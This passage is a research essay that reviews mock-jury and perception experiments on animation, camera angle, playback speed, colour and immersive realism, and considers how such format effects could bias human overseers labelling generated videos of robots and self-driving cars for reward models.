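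According to Roese and colleagues, this happens because a clear picture makes the causes of a crash easy to follow, and people mistake that ease for a sign that they would have seen the crash coming. Roese and Vohs (2012) warn that new tools for visualising data may also strengthen hindsight bias outside the courtroom.

Animation also produced an effect that Roese and colleagues had not seen before. *Concerns raised about the use of computer animations in court* (Jarrett, 2006) explains that participants whose animation stopped just before the collision rated a crash as more likely than any other group did, including those who had watched it happen. Diagrams had no such effect. *The Visualization Trap* (Roese and Vohs, 2010) compares this "propensity effect" to watching a hard-hit baseball and just knowing that it will leave the park. The effect disappeared when people paged through still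 pictures of the same traffic at their own pace.

Those high estimates may not be entirely mistaken. A crash is more likely an instant before impact than when a driver pulls out, and moving vehicles show how fast the gap is closing. The formats could therefore differ partly because the diagrams conveyed this information less well.

Calvillo and Gomes (2010), in *The hindsight bias in temporal predictions of animated automobile accidents*, got a result that is harder to interpret. One group watched eight animations, knowing only that some contained accidents, and stopped each one when they felt certain that an accident was coming. A second group watched each animation to the end, then replayed it and stopped it where they thought a new viewer would become certain. The second group stopped later, although ordinary hindsight bias should have made them stop earlier, because the crash would have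 seemed obvious sooner. Calvillo and Gomes call this hindsight bias, but it looks at least as much like the propensity effect, because the moving cars could have made first-time viewers certain early.

Roese and colleagues measured estimates of likelihood, but to reach a verdict, jurors must also get from likelihood to negligence. In American negligence law, a well-known test compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. Suppose a railing costs $10,000 and would prevent an injury worth $1 million. If the probability of injury was 0.5 percent, the expected harm was $5,000 and leaving out the railing was reasonable. If jurors believe the probability was 2 percent, the expected harm was $20,000 and the owner was negligent under this test. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen give evidence that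 people reason roughly this way. In ten experiments with 2,043 participants, harmful outcomes made people think the harm had been more probable, and they therefore attributed more negligence and blame.

Bennett's juries had to divide the fault, which may explain why animation made no difference to them even if it doubles hindsight bias. If an animation makes the crash look predictable, that counts against both the truck driver, who should have slowed down, and the girl, who should have waited. The two effects could largely cancel. The simulations also showed the truck missing the car, which may have reminded jurors that the crash was not inevitable. The experiment does not directly support either explanation.

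Hindsight also can't explain the results in the murder trial or the fatal fall, where everyone knew that someone had died and the dispute was about how or why. It is therefore a plausible explanation mainly when the question is whether someone should have foreseen harm. Some AI labelling requires a similar judgment. For the ASIMOV-2.0 safety test, raters marked the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. A rater who has already watched the injury happen might place that moment too early or too late, though none of the mock-juror experiments tested people doing such work.

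### Does an animation freeze a juror's view?

Dunn and colleagues also reviewed the earlier research and concluded that we know little about why animations have an effect or when the effect becomes a problem. Norris (2014), in *The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making*, looks for an answer in general models of how jurors decide.

Some of these models treat a juror as someone who updates a probability. After each piece of evidence E, the juror's belief in guilt G changes by Bayes' theorem:

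P(G given E) = P(G) × P(E given G) / P(E).

In this model, an animation is like any other piece of evidence unless it makes the juror certain. Once P(G) equals 1, the formula keeps it at 1, so no later evidence can change the juror's view. Norris suggests that a very convincing animation might have this effect.

In other models, a juror's view can stop changing before it reaches certainty. The juror keeps a running impression of how strong the case is and, at the end, compares it with the standard of proof. A "critical event" is a piece of evidence so compelling that the juror stops updating that impression. Norris's example is O. J. Simpson struggling to pull on a bloodstained glove at his murder trial. An animation could plausibly be a critical event too.

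Bennett and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of this idea, though their studies were not designed to test it. If the simulations had fixed jurors' views, people who saw them should have been less open to the defence evidence that followed. The second study shows what jurors thought just after the expert had spoken, and the first shows what juries decided after the whole trial. The company's share of the fault fell from 43.2 percent to 17.2 percent with the simulations, and from 39.1 percent to 21.2 percent without them. The fall was, if anything, larger among those who had seen the simulations.

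The check is rough because the two studies used different people, and only those in the first study deliberated. But if jurors' views had frozen, there should not have been a fall of 26 points. A more dramatic animation might still act as a critical event. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same jurors for their views after each witness.

### The story model

Bennett and colleagues preferred an explanation based on Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model. Witnesses give evidence in pieces, often out of order. According to the model, jurors arrange the pieces into a causal story and fill any gaps from their own experience. They then choose the verdict that best fits the story. A good story accounts for most of the evidence and is consistent, plausible and complete. Norris cites a review that found jurors were more likely to follow the weight of the evidence when they read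 it in story order.

An animation gives jurors a complete story because it can't easily leave a gap where a witness could say "I don't know". At the trial in Italy over the murder of Meredith Kercher, a British student, prosecutors showed a 20-minute animation in which digital figures of the three defendants attacked her. The figure of Amanda Knox, whom a court later acquitted, delivered the fatal wound. Photographs of Kercher's real injuries appeared between the scenes. No camera had recorded the attack and the forensic evidence was in dispute, so the animators had to supply much of what jurors saw.

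Norris connects this with the simulation heuristic, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People judge how likely an event was partly by how easily they can imagine it. In one of their examples, two travellers miss their flights, one by five minutes and the other by thirty. More than 90 percent of participants thought the first would be more disappointed, presumably because it is easier to imagine that traveller catching the plane. Viewers of an animation don't have to imagine the version it shows, so that version could seem more likely than one they have to imagine for themselves.

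The story model can explain why the simulations made no difference to Bennett's juries. The expert had already told them that the truck was going too fast and would have missed the car at 40 miles per hour, so the simulations added little to the story. Meyer's result also fits the model, since a defence animation that contradicted the bullet's path would have made the story inconsistent.

The result in *Technology on trial* is harder to explain in this way. The animation raised acquittals even when other key testimony contradicted it, which should have made the defendant's story less consistent. The model could still fit this result if the animation made his story more complete and this outweighed the contradiction. That may be what happened, but a model that can explain either result is little help in predicting the next one. To test this explanation, researchers would have to measure how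 consistent and complete each story seemed to jurors before they gave a verdict.

### Unfamiliar events

Bennett and colleagues also pointed out that most of their participants were drivers, so they could picture the junction from a description. They expected animation to help more with events outside jurors' experience. The other experiments broadly fit this expectation. Animation changed judgments about a plane crash, a fall from a building and two killings, but not decisions about who was to blame in the car accident cases.

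This may be the most useful pattern in the results, but it rests on a few cases that also differ in other ways. Bennett's juries divided fault among three parties, whereas Rempel and Burke's jurors decided whether to acquit. The jurors in the shooting and the fall had to work out what someone intended, which can be difficult even in a familiar setting. In Bennett's trial, the expert explained the alternative speeds aloud, so jurors who saw no simulation still heard the main point.

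Animation still seems to affect people in some ways even when they are familiar with traffic. Roese and colleagues used ordinary road accidents and found that animation more than doubled hindsight bias. Norris found that people blame a driver differently when they see an animated accident from another angle. People with driving experience may have less need for an animation to understand a crash but still be influenced by how the animation looks.

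If unfamiliarity increases the effect, labels for robots may be more vulnerable to it than labels for self-driving cars. Most overseers know roughly how long a car takes to stop, but few have any sense of how quickly a two-armed robot can pull its gripper away from someone's hand. None of these experiments used AI overseers, so this is a prediction.

### Motion

Two experiments suggest that movement itself matters. Stills had no significant effect in Meyer's shooting case, and the propensity effect disappeared when Roese and his colleagues replaced the animation with pictures. Drawing on a mock terrorism trial, Spiesel, Battye and Feigenson propose in *Animating the Bomber* that movement matters because it makes a scene more lifelike and because a steady flow of images makes it hard to attend to the details of any one frame.

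However, Roese's participants turned the pages themselves, so they gained control over the pace as well as losing the motion. Either change could have removed the effect. Which one did matters for labelling, because the contractors who drew reward curves for Rahtz and colleagues could move the video forwards and backwards with the mouse. That control may have protected them, but if smooth motion is enough to cause the effect, they may still have been exposed to it whenever they let the clip run.

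### How much mock jurors can tell us

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison or lose money because of what they decide. They are also usually students, as in the experiments by Bennett, by Roese, and by Rempel and Burke. Students may be more used to computer graphics than older jurors, and a consultant to Bennett and colleagues speculated that this would make them harder to impress. If so, the experiments could underestimate the effect of animations on real juries. But students also have less experience of weighing conflicting accounts, which could lead the experiments to overestimate it.

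The choice of exhibit is a more serious problem. Bennett and colleagues had 525 participants in their first study, but only one set of simulations. A different company might have chosen a closer view or a more detailed car, which might have changed the result. More participants make the estimate for that set more precise, but they don't show how animations in general affect decisions. Most of the other experiments have the same weakness. They also differ in the case, the comparison and the decision they measured, so when two results conflict, there are usually several possible reasons.

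Together, these studies support the claim that an animation can change a decision, sometimes by a lot and sometimes against other evidence. They don't support a single figure for the size of the effect, or some lawyers' belief that a good animation wins the case. The null result for Bennett's juries deserves particular weight because the oral version gave almost the same facts and the juries deliberated. Developers who replace a text summary with a video should therefore expect anything from no change in people's judgments to a large one.

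The effect is probably weaker in real trials. The trial behind Bennett's experiment lasted thirteen days and produced 4,000 pages of transcript. In a Florida case, the animation took up about six minutes of an eleven-day trial. Opposing lawyers can attack an animation, and jurors can talk each other out of a first impression. Norris calls experiments that vary only one or two things overly simplistic, because jurors at a real trial see an animation alongside many other pieces of evidence.

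That criticism applies less to AI oversight. Overseers usually judge a clip alone and hear no opposing side, so their work is closer to a simple mock-jury experiment than to a trial. The second study by Bennett and colleagues, in which people decided alone immediately after the expert had spoken, is probably the nearer comparison for a labelling project. It is also the one whose results did not rule out an effect of up to 14 points.

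## Do camera angle, speed and colour matter when the events are the same?

A developer who shows overseers a video must choose the camera angle, speed and colours, or leave those choices to a video model. Researchers have tested all three on human viewers, mostly with footage of police officers, athletes and drivers.

### Camera angle

Police video provides the most thorough test of camera angle. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) compared footage from cameras worn by officers with dashboard footage of the same incidents. In the first experiment, 250 people watched two shootings and a scene in which an officer broke a suspect's car window. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how strongly they agreed that the officer had acted intentionally. The average was 5.10 for the body camera and 5.61 for the dashboard camera.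 Body-camera viewers also blamed the officers less and recommended milder punishment.

In two more experiments, researchers staged scenes in which one actor bumped into another. They filmed each scene simultaneously with a camera on the first actor's chest and another at the side, three metres away. The average rating of intent was 2.66 from the chest and 3.25 from the side when the actors were men, and 2.79 and 3.58 when they were women. Because both cameras recorded the same events, only the view can explain the difference.

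Turner and colleagues tested whether people who look through an officer's eyes take the officer's side. They asked some viewers to imagine what the officer was thinking, which should have brought the dashboard ratings down towards the body-camera ratings, but the gap didn't shrink. They also told some viewers that the man who was shot was an innocent father of two, and that the broken glass had injured a baby. If viewers were shielding the officer from blame, this should have widened the gap. It grew from 0.23 to 0.47 points, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

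They prefer the explanation that a body camera rarely shows the person wearing it. In a sample of 393 police videos from YouTube, the officer was on screen 37 percent of the time in body-camera footage and 54 percent in dashboard footage. The researchers then filmed people doing clearly deliberate things, such as tipping over a cup or kicking over a bin. When the body-camera footage didn't show the person's limbs, the average rating of intent was 4.97. It was 6.46 when an arm or foot was in the shot, and 6.40 when a separate camera showed the whole body. A second experiment gave nearly the same pattern. Adding the person's name and photograph to the version without limbs made almost no difference.

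The actors meant to knock the cup over, so these clips have a right answer, and people's judgments were further from it when the view showed no limbs. I would attribute this more to missing information than to bias, because a viewer who can't see a hand push the cup has less reason to rule out an accidental nudge. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers moved the camera from the chest to the shoulder to bring the arms into view.

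A robot's cameras could create the same problem. If a robot knocks over a glass and the generated video shows the scene from its head camera, with the arm out of frame, an overseer might be more likely to call it an accident than one who sees it from across the room. None of the police experiments included a robot, and overseers may not think about a robot's intentions as they do about a person's. A prompt that asks only for "the robot's view" doesn't specify whether the arm should be visible.

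Camera angle can also change a decision. In the last experiment, 203 people who qualified for jury duty in Illinois read a police report about an officer who knocked on the window of a car stopped in traffic. The startled driver accelerated and crashed. Some participants read only the report, while others also watched 70 seconds of body-camera or dashboard footage. Of those who saw the body-camera footage, 48.6 percent would have indicted the officer for assault, compared with 70.6 percent of those who saw the dashboard footage, a difference of 22 percentage points. The difference for aggravated battery was 12 points, which could be chance with about 70 people in each group.

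People who only read the report rated intent lowest, at 2.10 on average, against 3.09 for those who saw the body camera footage and 3.63 for those who saw the dashboard camera footage. Yet 73 percent of the readers would have indicted the officer for assault, about the same share as in the dashboard group. Turner and colleagues had not predicted this and could only speculate about the reason. In a labelling project, a format can therefore push two labels in opposite directions, and we may not be able to predict how a camera angle affects "unsafe" from how it affects "deliberate".

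Across all eight experiments, the average correlation between type of footage and judged intent was 0.30. If we picked one viewer from each group at random, the dashboard viewer would give the higher rating about two times in three. The first study in Jones, Crozier and Strange's *Look there!* is consistent with this result.

Turner and colleagues trace the idea to experiments from the 1970s, in which observers attributed less intent to people who were less prominent in their view. They also cite work by Daniel Lassiter and colleagues that bears on recorded police interrogations. This work suggests that the effect arises mainly while people are watching, and less when they later remember what they saw. If so, asking overseers to think again after the clip has ended may not help much.

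Animated car crashes offer a looser comparison. In *Computer-generated images influence trial results*, Norris describes an experiment in which people who watched a crash from overhead tended to blame one driver, while people who watched from inside a car tended to blame the other. He calls the differences "stark" but gives no figures. The result fits the police experiments if the camera was in the car of the driver whom the overhead viewers blamed, because a camera inside a car hides its driver.

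Some changes of angle seem to matter very little. For *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, Mather and Breivik (2020) asked 80 elite English officials to judge 60 incidents from professional matches. Half the officials saw wide shots and half saw tight shots from a different position. The angle made no significant difference to how heavy the contact looked, how deliberate it seemed or which card the officials would have shown. Both angles showed the players from outside, so everyone involved was normally visible. Moving a camera closer may therefore matter less than switching to a first-person view.

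### Passengers, pedestrians and bystanders

The experiments closest to labelling machine behaviour are about self-driving cars. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, put 184 people into virtual reality and showed them a car that could not avoid endangering someone. Each participant watched the car veer one way, then the other, and chose the more acceptable action, much as annotators compare pairs of clips for a reward model. Some participants watched as a passenger, others as a pedestrian in danger or an uninvolved bystander. Half the cars had a human driver.

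In most of these dilemmas, viewpoint had no significant effect on people's choices. It made no clear difference when the car had to hit either a group with children or a larger group of adults, or either one person on the pavement or two on the road. When the car could hit either pedestrians or a parked van, almost everyone chose the van, whatever their viewpoint.

The exception was a scenario in which a car could spare the pedestrians only by driving off a cliff. Passengers were the least willing to accept driving off the cliff. The odds of accepting it were about 5.3 times as high for bystanders as for passengers, and about 3.6 times as high for pedestrians. For example, if 30 percent of passengers had accepted it, we would expect about 69 percent of bystanders and 61 percent of pedestrians to do so.

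Viewpoint sometimes changed how sure people were without changing what they chose. Among those who preferred to endanger the adults rather than the children, bystanders rated their confidence at about 36 out of 100, while the two groups of pedestrians rated theirs at 59 and 56. A project that records only the choice would miss this difference. The bystanders' lower confidence also counts against the assumption that a detached view gives people a firmer basis for judgment.

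In a second study, 368 people judged simpler five-second animations online, with a bird's-eye view replacing the bystander's view. The car could stay on course and endanger between one and four pedestrians, or swerve and endanger one person. For self-driving cars, people largely agreed across viewpoints. Most of the differences concerned human drivers, and they were inconsistent. When swerving put the driver at risk, people watching as pedestrians were quick to accept it, which looks like self-protection. But when swerving put another pedestrian at risk, people standing in the car's path needed three lives at stake before they accepted it, while everyone else needed only two, which is the opposite of what self-protection would predict.

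These studies also changed the participant's role along with the camera angle. A participant in the pedestrian's position was looking at a car that might kill them, and in the online study a written notice kept reminding people whose position they were in. The role alone may be enough to change a judgment. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes an experiment by Frank and colleagues in which people judged abstract scenarios from an assigned perspective. Those in the passenger's position were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, although most of them still preferred to sacrifice the passenger.

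Viewpoint mattered much less here than in the police videos, possibly because these dilemmas depend on how many people are in danger, which viewers can count from almost any angle. Another possible reason is that participants compared two clips from the same viewpoint. If a low camera makes every manoeuvre look 20 percent more frightening, it does so in both clips, and much of the effect cancels out. It would not cancel out in ratings of a single clip, or in comparisons where a video model has placed the camera differently in each clip.

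### Playback speed

In *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) ran four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a real murder and replays of violent contact in professional American football. People who watched in slow motion judged the action to be more intentional than people who watched at normal speed.

The most quoted figure from this work comes from simulated 12-person juries, which the researchers drew from their participants. According to the University of Virginia's *Study: Video Evidence May Be Misleading*, slow-motion juries were more than three times as likely to agree unanimously on first-degree murder. Requiring twelve people to agree magnifies a small difference between individuals. For example, if 82 percent of normal-speed viewers and 90 percent of slow-motion viewers would vote for first-degree murder, the chance of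 a unanimous jury is 0.82¹², or 9 percent, at normal speed and 0.90¹², or 28 percent, in slow motion. Most labelling projects average their labels or take a majority, so they should not expect anything like a threefold change.

Caruso and colleagues' explanation is that slow motion makes people feel that the actor had more time to think. To work out how long an event really took, a viewer has to correct for the playback speed:

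original duration = clip duration × playback speed.

Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example had one second to react to the pedestrian. At quarter speed, that second takes four seconds to watch. A viewer who thinks the clip is running at half speed will conclude that the robot had two seconds to react, and may judge a late swerve more harshly.

People are not very good at correcting for playback speed. *Time and video speed perception* (Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which viewers misjudged a clip's normal speed by up to 12 percent. *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips* concludes that such errors may be typical with ordinary footage, and that viewers most often underestimate a clip's speed.

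An obvious remedy is to show the clip at normal speed too, and this has already come up in court. Business Insider's *Study: Juries are more likely to convict people if they watch slow-motion video of a crime* describes the case of a man named Lewis, who was sentenced to death for shooting a police officer. His defence argued that slow-motion video could have made the shooting look premeditated. Prosecutors replied that jurors had seen the video at both speeds and knew that he had fired about two seconds after spotting the officer.

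Caruso and colleagues tested both safeguards. Seeing both speeds reduced the effect of slow motion but did not remove it. On the second safeguard, Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* reports that even when slow-motion viewers knew how much time had really passed, they still felt that the actor had more time and saw more intent.

In *Slow motion bias*, Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023) showed 40 people four basketball fouls at normal, half and quarter speed, with the speed stamped on the screen for half of the viewers. The stamp seemed to improve viewers' estimates of how long the foul had taken. It also lowered their ratings of intent overall, but those ratings still rose as the video got slower. This counts against the idea that people see more intent because they overestimate the time available, since correcting the estimate should then also correct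 the judgment. But with only 20 people in each group, the experiment can't settle the question.

Studies of referees have produced mixed results. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues, 2018) found that slow motion raised the odds of a harsher card. Mather and Breivik found no such overall shift among their 80 officials, who called the contact deliberate 53.8 percent of the time at quarter speed and 56.3 percent at normal speed. We calculate from the published test result that the data are consistent with anything from a 7-point fall to a 2-point rise, so a large increase in perceived intent is very unlikely for these officials and these incidents.

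Slow motion changed some of the officials' decisions. Incidents that had earned a yellow card on the field looked milder in slow motion, and those that had earned a red card looked more severe. Mather and Breivik suggest that slow motion may help officials tell the two apart. However, the officials agreed with a panel of senior referees about 55 percent of the time at either speed, so there is no sign that slow motion improved their decisions.

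Expertise alone can't explain why this result differs from Caruso's, because Spitz and colleagues also tested referees. The choice of clips may matter more. Mather and Breivik point out that Caruso's football experiment used a single tackle, whereas theirs used 60 incidents, some of which looked worse in slow motion and some better. Every clip in their study also lasted six seconds, so the quarter-speed version covered only 1.5 seconds of play and left out most of the build-up.

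The newest experiments support the original finding. In *The impact of video speed on intention attribution*, Schütz, Betsch and Plessner (2026) ran three experiments using clips, half a second to two seconds long, of stick figures committing fouls or attacking someone with an axe or a gun, and a fourth using real sports video. Each experiment had about 80 to 100 participants. Perceived intent rose steadily as the action slowed down in three of the four experiments, including the one with real video. Friendly or hostile crowd noise did not affect perceived intent.

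The stick figures also show why speed is a harder problem for generated scenarios than for recordings. A surveillance video has a true speed, so a slowed copy misrepresents it. A drawn figure that takes two seconds to swing an axe could be a fast swing in slow motion or a slow swing at normal speed. A slow swing gives the attacker more time to stop, so a viewer who sees more intent in it may be reasoning well. The same is true of a robot in a video made from a text prompt. Unless the prompt or a physics engine fixes how long the robot had to react, the video model sets it, which changes the event as well as how it looks.

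The playback speed of one clip could also affect how people label later clips. Mather and Breivik cite earlier experiments in which people who had watched slow motion for a while saw normal-speed movement as up to 30 percent faster. An overseer who has just studied several crashes in slow motion might think an ordinary robot is moving hastily. In Mather and Breivik's own experiment, however, the order in which officials saw the two speeds had little effect. Those who saw the slow clip first judged the contact to be heavier, but no more deliberate.

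### Colour

The evidence on colour is much weaker. In his review of courtroom animation, Norris cites an experiment he and Heather Reeves published in 2012 on how stereotypes affect judgments of speed and blame in animated accidents. He takes it as evidence that colour can influence these judgments, but doesn't say by how much. It is plausible that people associate certain cars with fast driving, and a prompt for "a car approaching a crossing" leaves the colour to the video model. But one experiment isn't enough to establish which colours a developer should avoid, or whether the effect is large enough to worry about.

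Colour can distort what a reward model learns even if overseers ignore it, as Kazantzidis and colleagues' recoloured racing game suggests. If a video model tends to give dangerous scenes dark skies, a reward model trained on images could learn to penalise dark skies, even though everyone who labelled the clips judged only the driving.

### Which effects are dependable

The effect of hiding the actor is moderate in size but the best supported. It appeared in all eight experiments by Turner and colleagues, with real and staged incidents, and it is consistent with decades of earlier research. The experiments with visible arms also suggest a cause. More independent research supports the effect of slow motion, some of it with larger samples, but the study with the widest range of incidents found no overall increase in perceived intent. Developers can expect slow motion to make some actions look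 more deliberate, but not necessarily in every clip or to every viewer.

The other effects are smaller or less certain. Viewpoint changed few of people's choices about self-driving cars, and the cliff result comes from one dilemma in one study. Norris's findings on the angle of an animated crash and on colour each come from a single experiment.

Most of the stronger results concern intent, which viewers have to infer. But a slow, close view may well help someone judge a physical fact, like whether a robot touched a pedestrian. The rules of football already make this distinction, recommending slow motion for facts such as the point of contact and normal speed for judging how intense a foul was.

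## Does a more realistic scenario lead to a better judgment?

People use the word "realistic" for at least three properties of a scenario. Visual fidelity is how closely it resembles what a camera would record. Immersion is the viewer's feeling of being present in it. Emotional vividness is how strongly it moves the viewer. A virtual-reality scene made of crude blocks can be immersive with little fidelity, and a written sentence about a screaming child can be vivid without a picture. (The λ setting in ReQueST controlled how plausible the events were, which is a separate property.) A developer who asks for a "more realistic" video of the delivery robot may well get more of all three, although they don't all affect judgment in the same way.

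### A crime scene in virtual reality

Reichherzer, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Bringing the Jury to the Scene of the Crime*, tested immersion with a fictional hit-and-run. After an argument between two students in a car park, a car hits and kills one of them. Thirty adults listened to short opening statements from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, then had five minutes to examine the scene. Half explored a laser-scanned copy of the car park in a headset, while the other half clicked through 32 still images, including views of the same reconstruction. Both groups saw photographs of the evidence and heard the same eyewitness.

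In the headset group, 13 of 15 people chose the graver verdict, death by dangerous driving, compared with 7 of 15 in the image group. Everyone else chose the milder verdict, death by driving without due care. The difference is 40 percentage points, but with so few people the data are consistent with anything from about 6 to 64 points. If one more person in the headset group had chosen the milder verdict, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

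The effects on memory were smaller. Headset users scored 53 percent on recall of the prosecution's account, against 46 percent for the image group, with no significant difference for the defence's account. Headset users also remembered more clearly where the evidence lay. Skin sensors detected no difference in emotional arousal, so the more serious verdicts probably didn't come from a stronger emotional reaction. However, a study this small could have missed a moderate difference.

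An earlier pilot by the same team, *Narrative and spatial memory for jury viewings in a reconstructed virtual environment* (Reichherzer, Cunningham and colleagues, 2018), also found that people remembered the layout of a scene more reliably after virtual reality than after photographs. But *Viewing mock crimes in virtual reality increases presence without impacting memory* found that virtual reality made people feel more present without affecting their memory. Virtual reality may do more to help people remember a place they can explore than an event they watch.

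Reichherzer and colleagues count the near-unanimous verdict as an advantage of virtual reality. However, they invented the case and made it deliberately ambiguous, so there was no correct verdict to compare it with. Fifteen people can agree because they all understood the scene, or because the same feature misled them all. That feature may have been the driver's viewpoint, which only headset users could take. Six of them said it influenced their verdict, and one wrote that the driver had "a clear view of what was in the car park". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of immersion from that of camera angle.

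### Moral dilemmas in text and virtual reality

*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) came closer to separating them. Participants at the wheel of a simulated car chose which of two obstacles to spare. In the first study, 85 people each made 20 choices in a three-dimensional street scene and 20 from text with simple markers on a grey background. About half wore a headset and had roughly four seconds to decide. The others used an ordinary monitor with no time limit.

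The format made little difference to most choices. In every condition, participants spared children about 90 percent of the time, women about 60 percent and elderly people about 10 percent. The comparison between headset and monitor was inconclusive for choices involving the victims' age, so the format may have affected those.

The clearest exception came from a second study, in which 93 people valued elderly pedestrians more highly in the street scene than in the text. The first study pointed the same way but was inconclusive. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that in the text, the word "elderly" makes age the only thing people know about the victim. They also suggest that the animated pensioners may have looked younger than intended, since some participants needed longer to tell them from other adults. If so, the street scene changed the pedestrians' apparent age as well as the format.

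Virtual reality has a much larger effect on the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the participant pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. In *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016), 10 percent of participants said in a questionnaire that they would push him, but 63 percent did so in virtual reality. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews many such comparisons. The table covers some of them, including both *Virtual Morality* experiments, and gives the share of people who sacrificed one person to save several.

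| Dilemma | Participants | Comparison format | Immersive virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, with a switch | 40 | 76% (text) | 95% |
| Trolley, with a switch | 60 | 77% (text) | 82% |
| Gunman in an art gallery | 116 | 67% (desktop) | 89% |
| Footbridge | 40 | 20% (questionnaire) | 70% |
| Footbridge | 62 | 10% (questionnaire) | 63% |
| Footbridge | 40 | 41% (questionnaire) | 54% |
| Footbridge | 107 | 31% (text) | 43% |

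All the differences are in the same direction, but they range from 5 to 53 points. Francis and colleagues suggest that seeing the five deaths outweighs the reluctance to push, although many people would expect a realistic victim to make participants less willing to kill.

Part of the gap may arise because the questionnaires asked people what they thought or would do, whereas people in virtual reality had to act. Sütfeld's participants chose between the same two lanes in every format, which may partly explain why their choices changed so little. But in the art gallery experiment, people acted in both formats and a gap of 22 points remained, so immersion probably has some effect of its own.

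Making the act more physical had no measurable effect on people's choices. In one experiment in the review, 56 percent pushed the man when they could feel the contact and 63 percent when they couldn't. In another, 64 percent sacrificed him whether they had to make a pushing movement or only a gesture.

People may also act in virtual reality before they have made up their minds. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality* (2021), some people in the virtual-reality version attributed their choices to error or impulse, while nobody in the paper version did. Sütfeld and colleagues found that giving people less than two seconds to choose weakened their usual preferences about age, perhaps because they pressed the wrong button or misread a figure. An overseer who has to label a scene as it unfolds could make similar mistakes, which a text summary would give them time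 to avoid.

### Gruesome photographs

Mock-jury research on emotional vividness has concentrated on photographs of injuries. *Impact of Gruesome Photographic Evidence on Legal Decisions* (Grady and colleagues, 2018) combined 23 studies with 4,868 participants. Gruesome photographs raised guilty verdicts or punishments by an average of 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. The effect was 0.45 compared with no photographs, but only 0.08 compared with neutral photographs. If half of the jurors in the comparison group would convict, gruesome photographs would raise that share to about 68 percent in the first case and about 53 percent in the second.

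Most of the effect therefore seems to come from having a picture at all. Wisconsin Law Journal's *The grim power of grim evidence* (2007) describes an experiment by Bright and Goodman-Delahunty that shows the same pattern. In groups of 34 mock jurors, 3 voted to convict after seeing no pictures (8.8 percent), 13 after seeing neutral pictures (38.2 percent) and 14 after seeing gruesome ones (41.2 percent). So a developer who removes the blood from a video may remove only a small part of the difference between judgments based on video and those based on text.

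Other experiments suggest that gore can affect judgments too. According to *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025), two experiments by Salerno found more guilty verdicts when gruesome photographs were shown in colour rather than in black and white. Colour made participants more disgusted, and disgust statistically accounted for the difference in verdicts. Disgust played this role in three of the six studies that tested it, and van Doorn and colleagues give those three more weight because they had better samples. Most of the evidence suggests that fear, sadness and most kinds of anger do not play this role.

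Disgust can also affect how people weigh unrelated evidence. Open Casebook, a site for legal teaching materials, summarises an experiment by Salerno and Phalen about a man who lost his leg when his car hit a guardrail. All participants read a description of the injury, and some also saw a picture of the severed leg. Those who saw the picture felt more disgust, and more disgust was associated with greater agreement with the man's other evidence, including evidence unrelated to the injury. Seeing a bloody collision could similarly affect an overseer's judgment of whether the robot's sensors had detected the pedestrian, even though the blood is irrelevant to that question.

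Vividness does not change every judgment. Phalen (2018) compared gruesome photographs in colour, the same photographs in black and white, and a written description. The format made no difference to whether forensic psychologists or lay people judged a defendant sane and competent to stand trial. Vividness can also turn people against the victim. In *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2020) combined 55 experimental results and found that people thought worse of innocent victims when the situation had more emotional impact. But the more emotional studies tended to come from a different period, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the pattern.

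### Vivid messages

Research on persuasion covers a wider range of vivid material, including concrete wording, personal stories and pictures. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. Without the most extreme results, the figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. Fewer than half of the individual effects were statistically significant, and some were negative, possibly because vivid details distracted people from the argument.

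Even the lower averages may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, which tends to remove small effects. The messages, many of them advertisements or health warnings, also differed from most labelling tasks. The effect on attitudes was larger for positive topics, such as a product, than for negative ones, such as detecting a disease. Clips of dangerous robots are closer to the negative topics.

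Blondé and Girandola cite two experiments in which people rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a dull one, although it had not changed their attitudes any more. A project team that designs labelling tasks by intuition could similarly overestimate how much a gripping video affects labels.

### The argument from forced detail

A realistic video can also mislead viewers, even if they stay calm, because it has to fill in details that nobody knows. A written report can leave out whether a pedestrian was leaning forward or what expression she had, but a realistic video has to give her some posture and expression. Viewers usually can't tell which details rest on evidence and which the renderer made up. If an invented detail affects the label, the label is partly a judgment about something that may never have happened.

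Let x stand for the unknown detail. Someone who took proper account of the uncertainty would average over its possible values:

P(unsafe | evidence) = Σ P(x | evidence) × P(unsafe | x).

The symbol Σ means we add the terms for every possible x. Suppose the delivery robot's log records the 40-centimetre pass but not whether the pedestrian flinched, and similar incidents suggest a 20 percent chance that she did. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of overseers would call the pass unsafe if she flinched and 30 percent if she didn't. The average is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40 percent. A video can show only one version, so either 80 percent or 30 percent of overseers would call the pass unsafe after watching it.

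If the video model showed people flinching about as often as they really do, this would average out across separate videos of many incidents. But a model trained on dramatic footage might show a flinch nearly every time, and the reward model would then learn that passing at 40 centimetres is worse than it is.

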